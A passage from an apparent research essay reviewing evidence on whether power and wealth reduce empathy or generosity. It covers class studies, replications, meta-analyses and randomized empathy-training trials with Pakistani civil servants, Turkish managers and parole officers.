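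Scholl and colleagues then tested whether briefly thinking about someone else would make people feel more responsible. They asked 76 students to write about a happy event, either in their own life or in someone else's, and then to imagine organizing a big sports competition. Students who had written about someone else felt more responsible for the athletes (6.99 against 6.36 on a nine-point scale). In a second experiment, 85 students imagined being either managers or assistants. Among those who had thought about another person, managers felt clearly more responsible than assistants (6.57 against 5.13), but the difference was not reliable among those who had thought about themselves (5.95 against 5.46). In both experiments, students rated their feelings minutes after writing, and none had to give anything up.

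Galinsky, who had done most to popularize the idea that power weakens perspective-taking, later argued that power and perspective-taking work best together. In a 2014 paper with Magee and others, people who had power and had also practised perspective-taking explained unwelcome decisions more candidly and respectfully. Holding powerful people accountable, so that they expected to have to justify themselves, had a similar effect. In a further experiment, pairs made more accurate decisions when the partner in charge had taken the other's perspective, because the two shared more of what they knew. The accountability result may be more useful to companies, since a board can more easily demand reasons from a chief executive than check whether she has imagined her staff's point of view.

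The supportive experiments deserve the same suspicion as the others, because they too are mostly small and rely on students and imaginary roles. No project on the scale of Many Labs 3 has repeated them.

### Does power make people less helpful?

Reduced empathy would matter less if powerful people still helped others. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 comparisons from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, in which researchers temporarily made some people feel more powerful than others. On average, power had no significant effect on helping, giving or cooperating. This held both when participants recalled having power, as in most of the comparisons, and when they were assigned roles.

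Although the average effect is near zero, some studies found that power greatly increased helping, and others that it greatly reduced it. Whether anyone was watching seems to have made a difference. Power increased helping by 0.75 of a standard deviation in the ten comparisons where others could see participants' behavior. It reduced helping by 0.37 of a standard deviation in the 13 where nobody could, though the plausible range just includes zero. Powerful people also responded better to appeals that mentioned a benefit to themselves.

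If this is right, powerful people care about their reputations at least as much as about the people they help, and we can learn little from a chief executive's public donations about how she treats her cleaners. It would also give some support to Smith, who thought that people of high rank needed real spectators. But 83 of the 106 comparisons didn't specify whether others were watching, so the finding depends on the other 23. In some entries in the paper's data, the sign of the effect also contradicts its range, perhaps because the researchers reversed some scores without changing the ranges. I would treat the result on visibility as a good hypothesis.

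### From students to people in office

These experiments can't show how ten years as a chief executive changes someone. A student who remembers captaining a hockey team returns to ordinary student life when the session ends. If empathy fades from lack of practice, as Zaki suggests, the decline could take years, and a half-hour study would not detect it. Such a study would also miss the hardening that Smith thought began as people rose to high positions.

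Long experience could also work in the other direction. A person who has held power for ten years may no longer feel powerful, especially if a board, a regulator and the press are watching her. The writing task gives people some of the feeling of power but no real authority, and the two have different effects. Wei and Jiao (2024), in *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power*, pooled 154 studies and found that the feeling explained behaviour better than the position did. Holding a powerful position made people bolder if it made them feel powerful, but the position itself also made them more cautious.

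Neither the original experiments nor the failed replications show whether holding office reduces empathy. The replications do remove one popular reason for thinking it does. Reviews such as *On power and its corrupting effects*, published in 2023, still cite the conversation and brain stimulation studies as evidence that power decreases empathy, though the first was correlational and the second had 45 volunteers. A better test would measure people's empathy before and after a promotion and compare the results with those of colleagues who narrowly missed it.

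## Surveys and field data on wealth and generosity

Money, like power, makes people less dependent on one another, so psychologists expected it to weaken empathy too. Wealth is easier to study outside the laboratory, because large surveys already ask people about their income and donations. For a few years the evidence seemed to show that rich people were less generous and less honest than poor people. Larger studies have since mostly found that rich people are slightly more generous and honest.

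### Expensive cars at the stop sign

*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported that drivers of higher-status cars were more likely to cut in front of other drivers and to ignore a waiting pedestrian. In June 2011, hidden observers at a four-way stop in the San Francisco Bay Area, where drivers should cross in the order they arrive, rated each approaching car's status from 1 to 5 by its make, age and appearance. Of 274 drivers, 12.4 percent cut in, and the odds of doing so were about 43 percent higher for each extra point of status. At a pedestrian crossing, 34.9 percent of 152 drivers failed to stop for a member of the research team who was waiting to cross, and the odds of this were about 48 percent higher for each extra point.

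Only 27 cars at the junction and 13 at the crossing had the top rating, and both results barely reached statistical significance. A car is also a rough guide to its driver's wealth. *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) adds that rich drivers can pay a traffic fine more easily, so they have less reason to obey the law even if they care about pedestrians as much as anyone.

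The paper's other five studies took place in a laboratory or online. In one, students compared themselves with people at the very bottom of society, which made them feel high in rank, or at the very top, which made them feel low. The experimenter then offered them sweets from a jar meant for children in a nearby laboratory. Students who felt high in rank took 1.17 sweets on average, and the others took 0.60. In another study, people played an employer filling a job that would end in six months, and the candidate wanted to stay for at least two years. They were about 4.5 percentage points less likely to say they would tell the candidate the truth for each rung higher they had placed themselves on a ten-rung social ladder. In a dice game fixed to total 12, people who placed themselves higher on the ladder overstated their scores by more.

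Piff and colleagues, including Dacher Keltner, explained these results much as Keltner had explained the effects of power. They argued that people with money depend less on others, so they pay less attention to what others feel and worry less about what others think. Such people, they said, come to put their own interests first and to see greed as acceptable. In the last study, lower-class people who had just listed three benefits of greed were as willing to steal or take bribes at work as higher-class people. The researchers concluded that rich and poor have much the same capacity for bad behaviour but different habits, and they named Bill Gates and Warren Buffett as exceptions to the trend.

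### Repeating the studies

All seven studies supported the hypothesis, which is suspicious. The psychologist Gregory Francis calculated that even if the effects were real, seven studies of that size would all succeed only about 2 percent of the time. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) report his calculation in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* and think some kind of bias, such as leaving failed studies unpublished, likely produces patterns like this.

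In *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023), Jung, Smeets and colleagues repeated the two traffic studies with larger samples. They preregistered their methods and analysis before collecting data, and found no evidence that people of higher status behaved worse. In *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed*, Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues repeated the greed study four times. When they combined their results with the original, thinking about the benefits of greed no longer changed the link between class and bad behaviour.

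*Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (Batruch, Sommet and Autin, 2025) tested 35 claims about class on 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. About half held up. Contrary to the claim about lying to the job candidate, people of higher class were slightly more honest in the United States, France and India, and there was no clear difference in Switzerland. The coefficient (roughly a correlation) was 0.03 in the United States and France and 0.12 in India.

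### What large surveys find

Korndörfer and colleagues had already used large, representative surveys to test the claim that the rich are more selfish. Their samples ranged from 1,421 people in a trust game to more than 37,000 who answered questions about volunteering. People of higher class were more likely to give to charity, gave a larger share of their income, volunteered more and were more helpful in everyday situations. The size of the difference varied with the country and the kind of help, but people of lower class did not do more in any case.

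This contradicts the common belief that the poor give a larger share of their income. American figures for 2007 seem to support that belief. Donors in the lower income groups, who earned $10,531 on average, gave 4.3 percent of their income, while donors in the top group, who earned $158,388, gave 2.1 percent. But the figures leave out households that gave nothing, and more of those are poor. Suppose that 30 in every 100 poor households give, and 80 in every 100 rich ones. (These two numbers are invented.) The average over all households is then

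poor: 0.30 × 4.3 ≈ 1.3 percent of income

rich: 0.80 × 2.1 ≈ 1.7 percent of income.

So poor donors can be more generous than rich donors even though the poor as a whole give a smaller share than the rich.

*Social class and prosociality* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2025) pooled 471 studies of 2.3 million people in 60 societies. Higher class went with slightly more prosocial behaviour (r = 0.065, with a plausible range of 0.055 to 0.075). Class accounts for only about 0.4 percent of the variation, so it is almost no help in predicting how generous a particular person is. The correlation was 0.079 when people gave up time or money and 0.039 when they only said they would. We would expect the reverse if rich people were merely better at sounding generous.

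The correlation was 0.065 in studies where others could see what people did and 0.016 where they couldn't. This resembles what Zhu and colleagues found for power, and it suggests that some of the extra generosity of the rich comes from concern for their reputation. But when Batruch and colleagues had people share tickets either publicly or privately, the effect of class did not differ between the two settings. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, notes that most of the pooled samples came from rich Western countries and that many of the studies were correlational.

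### Helping in person and helping with money

Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke, in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (2026), think both sides of the dispute are partly right. They argue that working-class people rely on one another for repairs, childcare and help in a crisis, and so feel more obliged to help someone in front of them, while richer people can better afford to help when it costs money. The effect of class should therefore depend on the kind of help.

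To test this, they reanalysed 245 of Wu's studies, with 679,721 people. They kept only studies that used objective measures of class, such as income or education, and recorded what people did rather than what they intended. They sorted the results by whether the helper dealt directly with the person in need and whether helping cost money. Each figure in the table is the correlation between class and helping, so a positive number means people of higher class helped more.

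| | Helping costs money | Helping costs no money |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contact with the person | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| No direct contact | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Rich people help more than poorer people, but the gap almost disappears when potential helpers meet the person they could help. That fits the theory, but the theory also predicts that poorer people should help more when help is face to face and requires no sacrifice, and they didn't. Stark and colleagues reply that such help is rare in real life, since helping usually takes time or effort.

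They also looked for the mechanism in a German survey, where people of lower class reported slightly less control over their own lives, and people with less control spent more time caring for others. By the researchers' coefficients, this lower sense of control accounts for about eleven seconds of extra care per working day for each point down the class scale, and most people are within a point of the average. The survey measured control only by asking people how far their lives depended on themselves. Someone who answers "not much" may feel connected to others, or may just feel powerless.

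In their final study, 958 people online each received either 50 cents or $2 and could share it with a partner. People with $2 gave 68 cents on average, or 34 percent of what they had, while people with 50 cents gave 20 cents, or 40 percent. People also offered more when the partner could reject the split and leave both with nothing. The researchers attribute this to dependence on the partner, but people may simply have wanted to avoid a rejection.

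### Letters from a grandfather

Surveys rely on people's own reports of their generosity, and rich people may feel more pressure to look good. Games can also make the rich look more generous than they are, because €10 means less to a rich player than to a poor one. Andreoni and colleagues designed a field experiment in a Dutch city to avoid both problems. They chose 180 rich households, with an average wealth of about €2.5 million, and 180 poor ones, with an average of about €27,000. Wearing postal uniforms, they put a letter addressed to someone else in each household's letterbox, as if by mistake.

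In a field experiment, rich and poor households received partly see-through envelopes containing a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson Joost. Each envelope also held either a €5 or €20 note or a bank-transfer card for the same amount. Only Joost could use the card, so a household gained nothing by keeping it. Rich households sent back 81 percent of the envelopes and poor households 38 percent.

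| | Rich households | Poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 77 percent returned | 28 percent returned |
| Bank-transfer card | 86 percent returned | 48 percent returned |

The cash may have tempted poor households more, but need for the money can't explain why they kept more of the transfer cards. Financial worry seems to explain part of it. Poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return a letter with each week after payday, while rich households did not. After the researchers allowed for this and for the distance to a postbox, the gap between rich and poor households in returning transfer cards was still 31 points.

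They also tested other explanations. Letters they posted directly in the same neighbourhoods almost always arrived, so postmen weren't stealing them. Most social-housing tenants they surveyed checked their post daily and knew how to return a letter. Making Joost sound poor raised the return rate in poor households only from 47 to 53 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers offered households €20 to post an envelope, 60 percent of poor households and 69 percent of rich ones did so. Rich households were therefore less likely to post a letter for their own benefit than for Joost's.

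This is good evidence against the claim that rich people are generally less considerate. But it concerns a single favour, which takes about three minutes, in one city. Nobody had to meet Joost, so it counts as help without contact in Stark's classification, and other studies also find that the rich do best at that kind of help.

### Games with millionaires

In 2015, Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy reported on games played by people with at least €1 million in the bank, a richer group than most psychologists study. In the dictator game, the millionaires gave more to people on low incomes than players in any previous study had given. They gave less when the other player could reject their offer.

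Stark's participants offered more to a partner who could reject the split, whereas the millionaires offered less. The millionaires may have treated the dictator game as a chance to be charitable and the ultimatum game as a negotiation. If so, their generosity depends on how they see the relationship, and an executive who gives freely to a food bank may still bargain hard over her cleaners' wages. The amounts in such games also mean little to a millionaire, and people who agree to join a study of giving may be kinder than those who refuse.

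### Law students and the leaky bucket

Laws and taxes can affect poor people far more than donations do, so what elites think is fair matters as well as what they give. The economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket, because some is lost on the way. Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits used this idea to study 208 students at Yale Law School, as Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill* describes.

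The students divided money between themselves and another person, and the cost of giving changed from round to round. Giving up $1 might provide the other person with $3 in one round and only 33 cents in the next. Someone who cares most about equality spends more on the other person when giving becomes expensive, because keeping the two of them level then takes more money. Someone who cares most about efficiency, meaning the total both receive, gives a lot when giving is cheap and little when it is expensive.

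Almost 80 percent of the Yale students leaned towards efficiency, compared with just under half of a broad sample of Americans, according to Harvard Law School's *Economic Inequality*. Berkeley undergraduates, whom the researchers called an intermediate elite, favoured efficiency by about three to two. Most of the Yale students were Democrats, so even many members of the party that favours more redistribution seem reluctant to accept much loss of money in the process.

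People can prefer efficiency without being callous, as the foundation head who chose the malaria programme over Daniel did out of concern for the total. But the Yale students were also more selfish than other Americans, and those whose choices in the game showed more concern for equality were more likely to go on to work for non-profit organizations. Many of the students had probably not yet held any power, so their preferences may come from their upbringing, legal education or the admissions process. If admissions selected people who already had these preferences, a course for people in office would come late.

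### Does low empathy make the rich utilitarian?

Stéphane Côté, Paul Piff and Robb Willer argued in 2013 that richer people are more willing to harm one person for the good of several, and that lower empathy is part of the reason. In the experiment that tested this explanation, 91 people each decided how much to take from one member of a group. Every dollar they took gave two dollars to each of three others in the group. The dollars were entries in a prize draw, and the person deciding gained nothing either way. People with higher incomes took more. But when the researchers first told participants to imagine how the loser would feel, income no longer made a difference.

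Two preregistered replications gave mixed results. In the first, with 226 people, imagining the loser's feelings made almost no difference to the link between income and taking. In the second, with 295 people, it weakened the link, as in the original. Pooling all three studies gives an effect a little over half the size of the original, and the true effect could be close to zero. Batruch and colleagues did confirm a simpler result in both countries where they tested it, the United States and India. In the trolley problem, people of higher class were more willing to sacrifice one person to divert or stop a runaway tram that would otherwise kill several.

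Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that rich people start with less empathy. The instruction told everyone to think about the person who would lose, but not about the three who would gain. Batson's students similarly moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list because they felt for her and overlooked the other children. By Bloom's standards, the richer participants who took more were choosing well, and empathy would have made their decisions worse. But a factory worker who loses her job for the sake of greater total profits might reasonably ask who receives the gains.

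### Giving more and noticing less

A rich person can give more money than others and still be less attentive to people. A founder might pay for a hospital wing without knowing that his warehouse staff learn their shifts only two days ahead. Neither donation records nor his answer to a survey question about volunteering would reveal this. The meta-analyses refute the claim that the rich are stingier, but leave open whether they are less attentive.

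The direct evidence that higher-class people notice others less is weak. Piff and colleagues cited earlier work in which higher-class people were worse at recognizing emotions and more likely to check their phones or doodle while talking to a stranger. Batruch and colleagues found that higher-class people reported less compassion only in the United States, and only slightly (a coefficient of 0.03). In three of the four countries, higher-class people were more influenced by context when judging emotions from faces, the reverse of the original finding. But higher class was associated with a stronger sense of entitlement in every country except Switzerland, with a coefficient of 0.25 in the United States.

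These tests measured how people responded to a face or a question. They can't show how often rich people encounter such faces. If Zaki is right that people mostly avoid empathy by avoiding the situations that call for it, a private car, a gated street and an assistant who reads the letters could make a person inattentive to others without changing his score.

### The very rich are mostly missing

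Surveys reach very few people as rich as the founders of large technology companies. Korndörfer and colleagues' German data on donations covered 9,363 households. If one household in 10,000 had more than €50 million, a random sample that size would include about one, which might well decline to take part. The rich households in the envelope experiment had an average wealth of €2.5 million, much of it perhaps in their houses, and some of the millionaires in Smeets's games may have been retired dentists or owners of a few shops.

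A small positive correlation between wealth and generosity among ordinary people may not continue up to billionaires. The economic explanation, that people help more when they can afford to, predicts little further change once a person has more money than he could ever spend. The psychological explanation, that independence makes people less attentive, predicts that the effect would keep growing, since a billionaire can depend on almost nobody he hasn't hired. At that level, researchers can mostly examine only public evidence, such as large gifts and billionaires' letters for the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away most of their wealth. Wu and colleagues' figures suggest that the rich look most generous in their public giving.

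## Randomized trials of empathy training for officials and managers

Whether training can make people in high positions care more about others is a separate question from what money and power do to them. Researchers have run many randomized trials of such training with nurses, medical students and volunteers, but only a few with people who have power over others.

### What training does for ordinary adults

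In 2016 Teding van Berkhout and Malouff pooled 18 randomized trials of empathy training, with 1,018 participants in total. *The effectiveness of empathy training in health care* gives the average gain in these trials as 0.51 standard deviations, adjusted for trials that may have gone unpublished. A gain of that size would put the average trained person ahead of about 70 percent of untrained people. Most of the courses were taught face to face, and the participants included health workers, students, patients and children.

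The latest pooled analysis, *The effectiveness of digital interventions for enhancing empathy in adults* (Williams, Xie and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It covers digital training such as apps, online courses, video games and virtual reality. Across 24 trials with 3,137 people, the average gain was 0.19. Correcting for missing unfavourable studies reduced the gain to 0.07, with a plausible range of −0.07 to 0.22, so there may be no gain at all. Six trials that tested people again one to twelve weeks later found a gain of 0.29, but with so few trials it is hard to tell whether unfavourable ones are missing. Williams and colleagues suspect that people need feedback and another person to practise with.

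Most of these trials relied entirely on self-reports, and people who have just been taught the value of empathy may rate themselves higher without treating anyone differently. Teding van Berkhout and Malouff did find larger gains on objective tests than on self-reports. *A systematic review identifying effective teaching methods and their combinations* found the same among doctors, but suggests a possible reason: the tests often resemble the training, so doctors may learn to do well on the test. Patients' own ratings improved less. The compassion training mentioned earlier made people more helpful in laboratory games, but none of these studies included anyone running a ministry.

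### Pakistan's new civil servants

*Altruism in Governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports the best-known trial with an elite, run with the academy that trains Pakistan's senior civil service. The paper calls the trainees "deputy ministers", but they are career officials, mostly in their twenties, who have just passed a very competitive examination and will go on to run districts, police forces and tax offices. In a survey of an earlier intake, 70 percent said they had joined for the perks and power rather than for public service.

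All 213 people who entered in one year took part. A random number generator assigned each of them to one of four recorded lectures:

- 53 learned that empathy would help their careers (the "empathy pays" group).
- 54 learned that empathy isn't fixed and that people can develop it (the "empathy can grow" group).
- 53 heard both messages.
- 53 heard an introduction to macroeconomics and served as the comparison group.

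In the "empathy pays" lecture, which lasted about 18 minutes, an economist asked why hard-headed firms like Google pay to teach staff to take other people's perspectives. She described a Pakistani official, admired for his efficiency and kindness, who had died in a plane crash. She cited a study of 436 employees of an American multinational, in which managers who scored higher on empathy had happier staff and 20 percent higher sales. She concluded that empathy was "the most sensible thing to do for your performance as a civil servant".

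Because of the pandemic, the officers watched the lecture at home, then wrote a short summary. Two weeks later they joined a two-hour Zoom session, where they discussed the lecture they had watched for ten minutes in small groups, listened to a 50-minute talk on emotional intelligence, and played twelve games that economists use to measure generosity and trust. Three months after the first lecture, the researchers gave each officer, again at random, either *Mindsight*, a popular book on empathy, or a textbook on statistics for economists. The officers wrote two essays on their book, and the best essays won vouchers worth up to $150.

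### What the officers did afterwards

The researchers then examined the officers' behavior outside the games. About two months after the lecture, volunteers from a blood bank telephoned the officers to ask for donations. Later the Academy let the officers choose between a talk by a senior official and a visit to an orphanage, and then between another such talk and a week of teaching in a poor school. The table compares the "empathy pays" group with the comparison group.

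| Outcome | Comparison group | Difference in the "empathy pays" group |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game (score from 0 to 1) | 0.50 | +0.06 |
| Gift to UNICEF for measles vaccine (score from 0 to 1) | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| Agreed to give blood | 19 percent | +21 points |
| Made an appointment to give blood | 15 percent | +26 points |
| Chose the orphanage | 26 percent | +49 points |
| Chose to teach in a poor school | 36 percent | +24 points |

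About six months after the lecture, the Academy's examiners gave the "empathy pays" group higher marks than the comparison group for teamwork, by 0.48 of a standard deviation, and for "soft skills" such as negotiation, by 0.55. Their marks in research methods were no better, as we would expect if the lecture had affected only how they dealt with people. Neither the officers who learned that empathy can grow nor those who heard both messages did better than the comparison group on any of these measures.

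### How much weight the results can bear

These are large effects for a lecture shorter than most lunch breaks. Mehmood and colleagues compare them with those of a year-long mentoring programme for German schoolchildren. But with 53 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only large effects. For a typical outcome, the smallest difference that such a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting is about

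2.8 × √(1/53 + 1/53) ≈ 0.54 standard deviations.

Most of the reported effects are about that size. A trial like this will usually miss a modest effect, and when it does detect one, the estimate is probably too large. The researchers calculate that their estimates are inflated by about 20 percent, but that figure is right only if the true effects are close to what they found. They also reshuffled the group labels a thousand times to see how often chance alone would produce such gaps, and the main results held up.

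About ten officers in the comparison group agreed to give blood, compared with about twenty in the "empathy pays" group. They agreed by telephone or made an appointment, and nobody recorded whether they turned up, so the claim in the paper's summary that donations doubled goes too far. The orphanage figure is also uncertain. The gap in the results table is 49 percentage points, which would mean that about three-quarters of the group went, but the researchers put it at about 20 in the text.

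The games involved no real money, so it was easy to be generous. The comparison group's average in the dictator game was 0.50, with very little variation, so presumably most of them said they would split the sum equally. The students in Wang and Navarro-Martinez's experiment, who divided real euros, gave away a little over a quarter. The officers also played in a live session supervised by the Academy, and may have wanted to look generous to their employer. In another game they reported the roll of a die, with higher numbers earning higher imaginary payoffs. The "empathy pays" group reported an average close to 3.5, as honest players would, but they had nothing to gain by lying.

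Callers from the blood bank told a random half of the officers that the bank urgently needed their own blood type, and told the others only that it urgently needed blood. The "empathy pays" group agreed more often than the comparison group only when the caller asked for their own type. In that case, roughly 70 percent of them agreed, against about 14 percent of the comparison group, according to the paper.

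Mehmood and colleagues think the officers imagined themselves in the place of people who needed blood, and gave when they could see that their blood would be useful. But the bank was short of every type, so an officer who thought carefully about patients should have responded to the general request too. Perhaps a request for one's own type is harder to refuse, though the comparison group readily refused it. Each of these smaller groups had about 26 people, so the pattern could also be partly due to chance.

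### Why a second message might cancel the first

Oddly, the officers who heard both messages did no better than the comparison group. They too learned that empathy is beneficial, and believing they could become more empathetic should, if anything, have helped, as it did in the studies Zaki cites.

The researchers explain this with a model from the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which people act kindly partly to convince themselves and others that they are kind. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2022), in *Training Effective Altruism*, an earlier working paper on the same trial, write it as

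U(a) = (v + y)a + µE(x | a).

Here a is how much someone does for others, and U(a) is how satisfied he is with doing that much. He helps partly because he values helping for its own sake (v) and partly for outside rewards such as promotion (y). E(x | a) is how kind he will seem to himself and others, given what he did, and µ is how much he cares about that judgement.

Teaching officers that empathy is beneficial raises y, so they do more good deeds. If they are taught that empathy can grow, the last part of the formula weakens, because a good deed today is poorer evidence of someone's character if that character may change by next year. Officers then have less reason to do good deeds. If they hear both messages, the two effects may cancel out.

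The officers who learned only that empathy can grow rated concern for others as less important afterwards, which is consistent with the model. But the model also implies that they should have behaved less kindly than the comparison group, and they behaved about the same. The researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't predict which effect will be stronger. A simpler explanation is that the combined lecture also lasted about 18 minutes, so the lecturer had to fit two messages into the time she otherwise spent on one. Chance in who joined the "empathy pays" group may also have inflated its results, in which case the 53 other officers who heard much the same argument are a better guide to its usual effect.

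### The missing policy results

About a year after the training, the researchers looked at letters that the officers had sent to the finance ministry recommending money for renovating schools and orphanages. According to the 2022 working paper, officers in the "empathy pays" group were about twice as likely to have recommended funding, and asked for between four and nine times as much. The difference appeared only among those who had also received the book on empathy, who were a fraction of a group of 53.

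The 2024 version omits these letters. It also omits the findings that the group wrote "we" and "us" more often on Facebook, based on the pages of 98 officers, and was better at guessing other players' choices in a game. In the 2024 version, the book made no significant difference to orphanage visits or volunteering.

The researchers may have been saving the policy question for a separate study. *Altruism and Policy* describes their plan to use government audits to track the officers' spending in twelve areas, one and two years after the training. They expected officers to spend more on health and education and less on their own security and offices. No results seem to have appeared. The trial gives good reason to think that some officers behaved differently for a few months, but until those results appear, there is very little reason to think that the training changed how they governed.

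The planned study would also show where the money came from. Extra money for orphanages is an improvement if it would otherwise have paid for an official's bodyguards, but if it would have paid for vaccines, the officers may have made the mistake that Bloom warns about.

### Prudence or sentiment

The lecturer told the officers that empathy would advance their careers. She never asked them to care about anyone, and an ambitious person with no concern for others could have followed her advice. He would visit the orphanage because the Academy kept a record of who went, and save most of his attention for people who could promote him. One sample question from the teamwork assessment asks what an officer should do if the Prime Minister wants more resources for his security detail while a provincial leader wants help with flood relief. An officer who empathizes to get ahead has more reason to empathize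 with the Prime Minister than with the provincial leader.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the lecture could have changed v, the officers' wish to help for its own sake, or only y, the outside reward they expected for helping. In 2022 Mehmood and colleagues thought it might have strengthened the wish to help. By 2024 they thought it had worked mainly through the outside reward. If the later view is right, the officers learned something closer to prudence than to moral sentiment, and their kindness should last only while they expect to be rewarded for it. Some of them will then notice colleagues rising by flattery, as Smith saw happen at court. The lecturer's evidence was also mostly about managers who were already empathetic, so it doesn't show that an official who becomes more empathetic will do better.

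The blood bank calls are the best evidence that the officers were moved by more than ambition. The callers came from outside the Academy, and an officer could hardly have expected a promotion for giving blood. But the result rests on only about ten extra people agreeing by phone to donate.

An appeal to self-interest can also be a respectable way to begin cultivating empathy. Mencius told King Xuan that protecting his people would make him ruler of all China. On Kim's reading, the king could come to feel more by acting first. A young official who teaches in a poor school for a week to improve his record might likewise come to care about the children. The researchers didn't measure what the officers felt, so they can't say whether this happened.

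### Twenty Turkish corporations

Alan, Corekcioglu and Sutter (2023), in *Improving Workplace Climate in Large Corporations*, tested a longer course with people who already managed others. They recruited 20 large companies in Turkey, in industries from textiles to defence. More than 3,000 head-office staff took part, about 17 percent of whom led a team. After collecting data in every company in 2019, the researchers randomly chose ten to take the course first.

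Before designing the trial, the researchers asked 68 current and former corporate professionals about the worst problems of working in large companies. Half ranked toxic relationships among the top three, and almost as many included difficult bosses. The course came from a consulting firm whose founders had burned out in corporate jobs. It had five two-hour online workshops, with actors, role-play and exercises in which bosses and subordinates swapped places. Over the next eight weeks, teams designed projects to improve how people treated one another and presented them to the company's top executives. One team proposed that colleagues exchange desks for a few hours and try each other's work.

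The researchers returned in the summer of 2021, shortly after the course, and had staff play games for shopping vouchers. In one game, two anonymous colleagues raced to type strings of letters and numbers, and the winner got 150 lira. Each could then spend up to 50 lira of their own to destroy some of the other's answers. Staff in the trained companies spent 12 percent less on sabotage. They also returned about 10 percent more money to colleagues who had trusted them with it, though they were not clearly more trusting.

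People in the trained companies rated their workplace as more collegial and more satisfying, by 0.21 and 0.27 standard deviations. They rated their bosses' empathy 0.22 higher, and they were 8 percentage points more likely to name their boss as the main person who helped them at work. These ratings are more informative than the self-reports in most empathy trials because they come from the people the bosses manage. But the staff knew their company had run the course, and some had attended it, so they may have been more inclined to see an improvement.

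Team leaders in the trained companies were also about 4 percentage points less likely to resign during the eight months of the programme. The government had banned dismissals throughout that period, so those who left had chosen to. This result deserves a little more caution because Alan and colleagues did not list resignations as an outcome when they registered the trial. They added them later, after seminar audiences asked for a more objective measure. The trial included 3,000 people, but the researchers randomized companies rather than individuals, so a good year in two or three of the trained companies could explain some of the difference.

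Only about 40 percent of the participating staff in the trained companies attended the course. Alan and colleagues counted everyone, whether or not they attended, which makes the comparison fair but probably understates the effect on those who went. The attenders were already more cooperative than their colleagues and scored higher on emotional intelligence, so the bosses who most need such a course may be the least likely to attend.

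The course also changed how leaders saw their bosses. Leaders in the trained companies were 28 percent less likely than other leaders to name their boss as someone who supported them, and more likely to name colleagues and subordinates. The drop came from leaders whose bosses had not taken part in the study. Perhaps these leaders had begun to expect more of a boss. If so, a company that trains its middle managers but not its senior leaders may lower the managers' opinion of those leaders.

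This trial is the closest to conditions at a technology company, because it studied well-paid professionals competing at head office. It offers good evidence that a fairly intensive course can make managers treat their own staff better, or at least make the staff think so. It doesn't show whether the managers treated anyone else better, because the study did not include customers or the manual workers whom most of the companies employed in large numbers. A manager could become much kinder in meetings and still ignore the effects of a plant closure on the surrounding town.

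### Half an hour for parole officers

The most important outcome of empathy training for people in power is how it affects those they have power over. Okonofua, Saadatian and colleagues (2021) measured this in *A scalable empathic supervision intervention to mitigate recidivism from probation and parole*, a study of 216 probation and parole officers in a large American city who together supervised 20,478 people, or about 95 each. The officers aren't an elite in the sense used here, but they have far more power over a person on parole than most executives have over an employee.

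CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews programmes, describes the exercise, which took 30 minutes on a computer at work. Officers first answered questions about why they had taken the job and what they found fulfilling in it. They read an article about how people on parole try harder when they feel respected and heard. Next they read about an officer who had abused his power, and said how responsible all officers were for what he did. They then read about a serious crime by someone on parole and rated how responsible everyone on parole was for it. This was meant to show that blaming everyone on parole made no more sense than blaming every officer. Finally, they put the argument in their own words in a letter of advice to a new recruit. A randomly chosen comparison group did a similar exercise about using technology to stay organized.

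Over the next ten months, recidivism, meaning a return to custody, was 13 percent lower among people whose officers had done the empathy exercise, according to official records. Those officers also remained less inclined to blame everyone on parole for the acts of a few. Okonofua and colleagues also report fewer violations of parole conditions, but the Justice Department's reviewers found no significant difference in violations. The reviewers rate the programme "Promising" based on this one trial.

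In some ways this is the most convincing of the three trials. The researchers used official records rather than officers' self-assessments, followed the officers for longer than most empathy trials do, and looked at the people affected. But the records gave only monthly percentages for each officer's whole caseload, so nobody can trace what happened to individual parolees. Officers usually have some say in whether a person who breaks a rule goes back to jail, so some of the fall may reflect more lenient officers rather than better-behaved parolees, and the two have different consequences for the public.

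It is also hard to say how much of this was empathy. The officers practised fairness, such as not blaming a whole group for one member's crime, and were reminded why they had wanted the job. They didn't have to share anybody's feelings, so the result is consistent with Bloom's view. It also fits Zaki's view that people in power often have the capacity to understand others but lack a reason to use it, because half an hour is too short to build a new capacity.

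### Attempts to repeat the results

Other researchers do not seem to have repeated any of the three trials with people in comparable positions. Okonofua and two colleagues reported in 2016 that a similar exercise for schoolteachers halved the rate at which they suspended pupils, which gives the parole result some support, though from the same research group. Mehmood and colleagues call their own findings a first step that needs replication. *Intergenerational Transmission of Conservative Social Norms* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021) is a registered trial with Pakistani schoolteachers that includes the messages that empathy is useful and that it can grow, and would also measure the effects on pupils. Its results don't seem to be available yet. The Turkish trial can't show whether the gains lasted for years, because the companies in the comparison group were due to take the course as soon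 as the first results were in.

Nobody has run such a trial with the founders or chief executives of technology companies. It would be hard to do because there are too few of them to form large random groups, and they would have to agree to take part. The Pakistani academy made its lecture compulsory and warned officers that they might face disciplinary action if they shared the material. The parole officers took part during working hours, at their employer's offices. A board might be able to send a hired chief executive on a course, but a founder who controls the votes can decline. The Turkish figures suggest that the people who accept will often be those who were already easier to work with.

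## Natural experiments on social contact and elite education

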